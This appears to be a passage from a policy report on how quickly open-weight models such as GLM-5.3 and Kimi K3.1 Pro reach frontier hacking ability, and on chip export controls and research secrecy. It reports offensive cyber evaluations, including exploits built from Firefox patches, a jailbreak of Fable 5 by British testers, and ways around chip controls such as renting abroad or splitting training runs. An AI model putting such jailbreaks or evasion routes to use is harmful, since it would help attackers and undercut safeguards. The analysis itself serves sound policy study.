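Zhipu's first headline figure does not show that GLM-5.3 caught up, because GLM-5.2 scored nearly as well as the other models on the same test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that this was slightly higher than the 83.8% Zhipu gave for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But all eight models in Zhipu's comparison, including GLM-5.2, scored between 77% and 85%.

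ExploitBench separates the models much better.

| Model | Announced or released | Access | ExploitBench score | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Approved partners | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Approved partners | 78.0% | Zhipu's comparison |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Anyone | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Anyone | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
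| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Anyone | 54.4% | Zhipu |

The best open-weight score rose from a little over half of Mythos Preview's in July to 95% of it a month later, although Mythos 5 had scored much higher by then. Comparing scores from different testers is risky, and Zhipu counted each model's best result from three runs at each task. But Zhipu's scores for GLM-5.2 (24.4%) and Kimi K3 (32.2%) are close to the government's, so its method probably did not inflate GLM-5.3's score by much.

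According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training". The two models came out 59 days apart. On ExploitGym, a larger test with 869 tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 39 within six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130. The two strongest American models in Zhipu's comparison solved 247 and 293.

The model card calls the hacking skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than Zhipu had expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments. Anthropic had reached the same kind of ability without security training, so developers can get it in more than one way. A developer that knows which ability it wants can train for it directly, which may be why Zhipu needed only a small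 part of the time it takes to develop a new base model. The answers that Anthropic accuses Zhipu of collecting from Claude may also have helped.

Independent tests broadly support Zhipu's account. CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which says that Anthropic had expected other models to gain Mythos Preview's exploit-building ability eventually, and that "those models have now arrived". By Anthropic's judgement, a comparable open-weight model had come out about three months after the May forecast, which had predicted at least six. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making unrestricted models look dangerous, but it was also admitting that the head start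 it had given defenders was over.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. The model completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The first closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

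Irregular also found that tests using public code can overstate a model's ability to find flaws. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Closed models did the same thing, so this probably distorts absolute scores more than it distorts the gap between open and closed models.

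Real software is a better test. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How researchers measure the lag

A single comparison can mislead, as CyberGym did, so several organisations now measure the lag between open and closed models across many tests. The basic method is the same. The researchers test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did equally well and count the months between the two releases:

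lag = t_open − t_closed(s)

Here t_open is the release date of the open-weight model, s is its score, and t_closed(s) is the release date of the first closed model to score at least s.

In July AISI used this method on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones for security experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the long simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

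AISI trusted the network result less because it had only a few such simulations. It also couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

CAISI combined many tests into one scale, on which every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

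odds ratio = 10^(d/400)

where d is the difference in points between two models. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91% of them. On this scale GLM-5.2's hacking skill was similar to that of Opus 4.6, the same four-month lag that AISI found on its short tasks. GLM-5.2's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

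Epoch AI found the reverse, with a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3's hacking ability level with that of closed models six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the average lag since January 2026 was four months, up from three in its earlier estimate. The two organisations used different tests and models, so there is no good evidence yet on whether hacking skill spreads more slowly than other abilities.

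Some of the disagreement about GLM-5.3 may come from measuring the lag on different dates. If the model roughly equalled Mythos Preview, the lag was a little over four months when Zhipu announced it. But no better open-weight model appeared over the next two months, so Mythos Preview was more than six months old when Epoch AI published its estimate on October 16. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. The shortest lag is the one to prepare for when planning defences.

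Developers' own scores are a poor basis for these estimates. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but when CAISI used a private test that no model could have seen in training, GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By December AISI had an answer in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Moonshot's latest model with Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with better defences than the old one.

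The first, Doing Life, was a small company network with live antivirus software on every machine and its weaker login methods switched off, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, Zero Energy, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

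Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more skilled. Anthropic had a better model than Mythos 5 by then, so the frontier was still ahead. Anyone defending a small company would have had more reason to worry about the increased skill of open models than about the gap.

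Kimi K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had reduced its offensive abilities before release because of fears about AI-assisted attacks, as AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The reduction targeted exploit writing, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Attacking a network also requires planning, moving between machines and recovering from mistakes, which a good general-purpose agent can do with little skill at building new exploits. AISI's result therefore suggests that removing one dangerous skill from a capable agent may leave most of the danger in place. It is not evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 on something like ExploitBench.

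Like GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have improved mostly through post-training. Maier writes that Moonshot built it on the same base as Kimi K3 and gave it far more reinforcement learning. So two Chinese companies made large gains within about three months by further training models they already had.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these lags are measured between public dates, but a developer may have a model for months before anyone outside knows about it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In September 2024 it reported that the full version of o1 had scored 74% on the mathematics competition, but it released only a weaker preview that month and the full version in December. Counting from December instead of September shortens R1's lag from four months to under two.

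The true lag between developers is

D = P + h_c − h_o

where P is the lag between the two public dates, h_c is how long the closed developer held its finished model back, and h_o is how long the copier did the same. Suppose that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for three months before announcing it, and that Zhipu had GLM-5.3 for one. (Both numbers are invented.) The public lag of a little over four months would then be a true lag of a little over six.

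Unreleased frontier models make the true lag longer than the measured one, but copiers also delay their releases, which partly offsets this. In the extreme case, DeepMind's Gopher, public dates would put DeepMind a year and a half behind OpenAI, although it had needed about seven months. Chinese companies that compete by publishing quickly probably hold their models for less time than DeepMind held Gopher, so the true lag today is likely to be somewhat longer than the measured one. Developers also have stronger models that they may never release, and outsiders can't measure the lag behind those.

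The extra months may matter little to the argument against relying on nonproliferation, because banks and hospitals cannot prepare for a capability they have not heard of. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret for three months before its announcement, the true lag would have been three months longer, but outside defenders would have had the same amount of time to prepare. They would have benefited only if Anthropic had used the extra time to warn them or fix their software. Secrecy could also delay copying by hiding that the capability exists, but GPT-5.5 was nearly finished before Anthropic announced anything.

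### What small groups have managed

Small groups rebuilt two of the four earlier models: GPT-2 (Gokaslan and Cohen) and AlphaFold 3 (Wohlwend and Corso's team). Both teams had a detailed public description to work from, and neither needed more computing power than a university laboratory or a cloud company's research programme might provide. The volunteers who tried to rebuild GPT-3 had many of the same advantages, but they ran out of computing power long before their models reached its size.

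Well-funded companies built all the recent copies of dangerous frontier capabilities. One of them, Zhipu, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and CAISI reports that its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market debut in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Zhipu is small compared with Anthropic, but it has far more resources than a criminal gang. Its success suggests that a growing number of companies can reach frontier capabilities.

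The reliance on post-training is the best reason to think that small groups could eventually do the same. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June, so in principle anyone could have downloaded it and tried to make the same improvement. Small teams have already copied the method on a small scale. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley spent about $30 to reproduce its self-checking style of reasoning in a small model that played a number puzzle. But practice problems and answers for a puzzle are easy to generate, whereas Zhipu had to build realistic security exercises and run a model with hundreds of billions of weights through them repeatedly. Zhipu has not said what that cost. No small group is known to have made a comparable improvement.

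A small group does not need to rebuild a model whose weights are published, because it can download them. Zhipu's page for GLM-5.3's weights recorded 410,074 downloads in a single month, although many of those were probably automated or repeated. The model has 753 billion weights, so it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory if each weight takes up one byte, as much as 24 top gaming cards have in total. That is too much for most home computers, but one rented server with eight large AI chips can hold it. Other people had published 37 compressed versions, which need less memory.

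## Controls on chips and computing power

One server with eight AI chips can run GLM-5.3, but Zhipu needed far more hardware to train it. Governments that want to slow the spread of AI have therefore concentrated on chips, the one major input that nobody can copy. Premise 3 is that controls delay the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it. If any control could disprove that, it would probably be a control on chips.

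### Why chips make a good chokepoint

A chokepoint is a scarce input that a government can restrict to control what people make from it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is a good chokepoint because governments can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies supply it.

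A large computing cluster is detectable because of its scale. By one estimate, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and the builder has to arrange permits and a power supply. Satellites can spot most such sites, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. A determined owner might also put the chips underground, at considerable extra cost.

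Computing power is "excludable," which means that the owner of a chip can stop other people from using it. Anyone who wants computing power has to own chips or rent them from someone who does, and the owner can cut off a renter. Nobody can cut off the readers of a published paper or the users of a downloaded model. Computing power is also quantifiable, and much easier to measure than a laboratory's talent, because an inspector can count the chips and look up how fast they are.

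A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for AI chips in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new competitor is unlikely to appear quickly. A few governments can therefore affect most of the world's supply by regulating these companies.

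These advantages shrink as the number of chips falls. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, which is too little to detect by satellite. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips. They expect controls to work less well on small users of released models, and recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated.

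### How the controls work

The oldest tool is the export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. It decides which chips are covered partly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = S × b

S is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, and b is the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

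The first rules also depended on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. BIS extended the rules to cover such chips in October 2023.

A country cap limits the total computing power that buyers in one country can import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have applied caps to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could exceed it. The framework also required licences to export the weights of the most capable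 closed models.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody knows whether its country caps would have worked.

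Customer checks apply to people who rent computing power. A cloud company has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, much as a bank does, and may have to report very large jobs to the government. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI development outside China takes place on rented chips and that a few large companies own most of the data centres, so those companies' records could cover a lot of computing power. Small customers would be far harder to screen, because there are so many of them.

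Location checks are meant to reveal chips that have left the country they were sold to. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, t is the time for the round trip, and v is the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Network delays lengthen the round trip, so the real distance is shorter.

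Nvidia plans to require location checks from cloud companies outside the United States but has not given a start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but a customer in Beijing may still be using a chip that is in the right building in Malaysia.

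Reporting thresholds apply to training runs rather than hardware. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later used the same threshold in a law. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to test it and report serious incidents.

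### American rules on sales to China in late 2026

The current rules treat the H200 differently from newer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, calls for case-by-case review of applications to export H200s and weaker chips to China. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and total shipments of the product to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

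Officials still presume that they will refuse licence applications for better chips, such as Nvidia's B200. They presume the same for applications to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad. In May, BIS reminded exporters that supplying such companies requires a licence (Quartz, 2026). The reminder came amid questions about whether Chinese firms had obtained advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

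In November the American government extended the controls to cover renting chips as well as buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies in those five countries are mostly exempt from this second requirement.

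The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP, whether in one data centre or in several that work as one. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence.

That limit equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, so the run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. It would take about five months on 760 H200s, which calculate about as fast as the chips DeepSeek used. R1's post-training, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000, would take eight days. Both models are nearly two years old, and recent ones probably needed much more computing, but the limit still allows serious AI development.

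A shortage of chips in China is not good evidence that American controls are working, because the Chinese government has also restricted imports to encourage its own chip industry. In July an American official said very few H200s had reached China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says that by November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

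### How much gets through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would fill seven clusters of 20,000, although smuggled chips tend to arrive in smaller lots and go to many buyers.

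Prosecutors have probably caught only a small part of this trade. A federal case unsealed in December 2025 involved $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or 4% of the central estimate for one year of the trade. On the day the case became public, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

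Black-market prices suggest that the controls still have some effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price of a rack of B300s, one of Nvidia's newer chips, had surged to $2.8 million. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as they liked, competition should push the price down towards the legal price.

Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used a Singaporean subsidiary to gain access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway (Morales 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Nscale, the British company that supplied the chips, got 73% of its 2025 revenue from the subsidiary. Based on Morales's chip count and Nvidia's specifications, the chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 72 million, six times the new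 limit.

Under the new rule, the company that rents chips to ByteDance would need a licence, unless ByteDance used them only to recommend videos and products.

American officials are also looking at Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that it is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If even a small part of Megaspeed's capacity served Chinese developers, renting may have provided as much computing power as smuggling did.

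China also makes its own chips, though estimates of how many are rough. *BIS Reverses Course*, published by Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, implies that China will make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. On that estimate, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal more than a year of Chinese production. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's best machines, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce. But James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that domestic chips already dominate the Chinese market. Sastry and colleagues had warned that controls would encourage this kind of separation, and the supply chain is likely to become less concentrated the longer the controls last.

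### Training spread over many sites

Controls on large clusters would be easier to evade if developers could train a model across many small ones. In ordinary training, the chips have to exchange their updates to the model after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, that is about 144 gigabytes. The connections inside a server can carry this in a fraction of a second, but a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take about 19 minutes.

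In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. Later projects also compressed the changes before sending them.

Among the largest documented runs of this kind is Covenant-72B, which participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens and released in 2026. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run took about

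6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

This is less than a twentieth of the European threshold and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 frontier model.

Several things limit the size of such runs. Each site usually must hold the entire model and the extra data that training requires. For a model with 72 billion weights, this can take more than a terabyte of memory, so even one participant needs a server with about eight top chips. Splitting the model between sites reduces the memory each one needs but requires far more communication. Copies of the model at different sites also drift apart between exchanges, so each additional site contributes less. Spreading a run out makes it harder to detect, but the participants still have to pay for all the computing.

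Large companies also link their data centres, but they do so because a single site may not have enough power or cooling for more than 100,000 chips (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. These companies use very fast private connections, and each of their sites is still large enough to find. The November rule counts linked data centres together, but a customer who rented 700 chips from each of several unrelated companies might escape notice.

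### Why a fixed threshold loses its grip

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed to reach it falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a copier needs

K(t) = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

The table uses two of the estimated rates of algorithmic progress, 6-fold and 2.8-fold a year. The other assumptions are that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run lasts 90 days, and the rent stays at $2 per chip-hour.

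| Years after the first run | Operations needed, at 6-fold a year | H100s needed | Rent | H100s needed, at 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $139 million | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $23 million | 11,500 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | $3.9 million | 4,100 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | $640,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 25 | $110,000 | 520 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 | $18,000 | 190 |

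A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover the first developer but not anyone who copied the capability a year later. The European threshold of 10²⁵ would work for longer, but copying the capability would take less computing power than that after 15 months at the faster rate and 27 months at the slower one.

Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up. At the faster rate, by the third year they would need a report from anyone who used 150 chips for three months, which would include many start-ups and some university laboratories. By the fifth year they would need one from anyone who rented four chips, including students. Almost all of these users would be doing harmless work, and the few with something to hide could split their work between cloud companies. The slower rate gives regulators more time, but even at that rate 190 chips would be enough after five years.

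*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) notes that supporters of compute thresholds want regulators to adjust them over time, but that it is unclear what evidence or procedure regulators would use. A regulator who wants to monitor only the frontier should raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one who wants to keep monitoring a fixed capability has to lower it.

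Training thresholds also work poorly for capabilities that developers add to an existing model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A small group could make a released model considerably more dangerous with much less compute.

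### Large clusters and small groups

Chip controls can make it harder to build the largest clusters. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 because it had too little computing power. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the American frontier, with some help from distillation if Anthropic and the American agencies are right. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, but nobody can measure by how much.

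A group that only wants to run a released model needs far fewer chips. Eight H200s are enough for GLM-5.3, and their combined TPP is about 1% of the limit in the November rule. Even at $5 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $29,000 a month, well within the budget RAND assigns to a criminal group. The Diffusion Framework, the most ambitious of the American schemes, would not have changed this, because it let most buyers import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without counting them towards the country's cap.

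Adapting a model takes more computing than running it, but not necessarily much more. In a little over three months, a group with 64 chips could do as much post-training as DeepSeek reported for R1. The group would still need good training tasks and people who knew how to use them, which chip controls don't affect.

Controls on large developers could still protect people from small groups by delaying the models those groups would download. This works only if developers short of chips do not respond by publishing more model weights. A chip shortage kept Moonshot from serving all its customers. It may have slowed Kimi K3's training, but it also made publishing the weights more attractive.

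## Controls on published research, models and access

Chip controls do little to stop a small group from running a model whose weights are already public. A company or government can act earlier by keeping training methods secret, withholding the weights or limiting who may use the model. If premise 3 is right, these controls too can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Earlier American attempts to suppress an article about the hydrogen bomb and to restrict exports of encryption software both failed, though only some of the reasons apply to AI.

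### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had taken five undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. Over six months he toured weapons plants, interviewed employees and worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb. The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy in March 1979. The government asked a court to stop publication, arguing that information about weapon design is secret under the Atomic Energy Act even if a private citizen works it out.

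In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get a bomb sooner. A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the magazine, whereas wrongly letting it publish might result in a nuclear war.

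The ban lasted six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union visited the Los Alamos library and found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs that officials had declassified by mistake. Scientists at another government laboratory complained that the lawsuit had confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Wisconsin paper printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

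The government failed because several people could work out the secret separately, and it could sue only the ones it knew about. AI has the same problem, probably in a worse form, since thousands of researchers at rival companies work on similar methods. But hydrogen bombs did not spread quickly after the article. The next country to claim a test was India in 1998, and many experts doubt that its device fully worked. Nobody can say whether the article helped anyone, but building a hydrogen bomb still required a large industry. Readers of a paper on AI training face a similar barrier, which people can avoid by downloading a trained model's weights.

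### Encryption software

From 1954 the United States classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In the early 1990s the government readily approved only weak versions of encryption software. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many keys to try in the American version.

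In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a free program that gave anyone strong encryption for email. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, says he rushed to finish it before Congress could outlaw such software. Users soon spread it around the world, and Zimmermann thought its "forbidden" flavour made it more popular. The government investigated him for possibly breaking export rules but dropped the case in January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). By then MIT Press had printed PGP's code as a book, which people could scan back into a computer. The State Department had ruled that it did not control the export of another printed book of encryption code, but that exporting the same code on a floppy disk required a licence.

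Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one in his favour in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can express ideas, and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment by giving officials almost unlimited power to suppress that expression. The ruling never became a lasting precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its rules, and a judge eventually dismissed the lawsuit.

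Foreign competition was at least as important as the lawsuits. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about a year and a half earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones. Brokat, a German company, started by offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers could, and had won half the European internet banking market. A group that campaigned against the controls partly funded the survey, and a 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their makers claimed. Even so, the controls were costing American companies sales and could no longer keep strong encryption from foreigners.

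While they lasted, many people, including Americans, used the weak version of Netscape because the controls made the strong one harder to get. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the simpler rules that took effect in January 2000. Under these rules, the government no longer tried to keep strong encryption from the public, but it kept the power to review sales to foreign governments and armed forces.

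Like encryption, AI has capable foreign suppliers, and customers with legitimate uses for it. Copying is a problem mainly for open-weight models, which can run on users' own computers as PGP did. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for weights than for source code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. Encryption mainly protects its user, whereas a model that builds exploits can also be used to attack other people. A government might therefore accept greater drawbacks to control AI than it did to control encryption.

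### Secrecy at AI companies

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, since AI would eventually become extremely powerful. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade large developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some of their questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and computing.

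The argument for secrecy is that a developer can start it immediately, without a law or an agreement with rivals, and that it makes others repeat expensive experiments. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe added in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers cannot assume that publishing their work will help defenders, because some of the weaknesses that AI exploits are social and have no quick fix. Publishing a software flaw, by contrast, often helps defenders because the software's maker can fix it.

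Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's safety claims and gives governments less warning of new capabilities. Companies also have a commercial reason to describe their trade secrets as a safety measure. One company's secrecy does not stop others from publishing. DeepSeek published the method behind R1 although OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning.

Zhipu has also been fairly open about how it trained GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it used AI agents to build many of the model's practice tasks. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Zhipu trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Zhipu didn't disclose the training data, but other developers now know a way to produce such tasks in large numbers, which might otherwise have taken them months to work out.

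Developers can publish their safety test results while keeping their training methods secret. The results still show rivals what is possible, but defenders need the same information to prepare.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the American government tried to control who could use Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic had just released two versions of it. Mythos 5 was for approved users only. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, and was available to everyone.

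A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies of AISI as saying that the British testers developed one for Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to take several harmful steps in a row. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, reportedly told American officials that its researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that attackers could use. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused.

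On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

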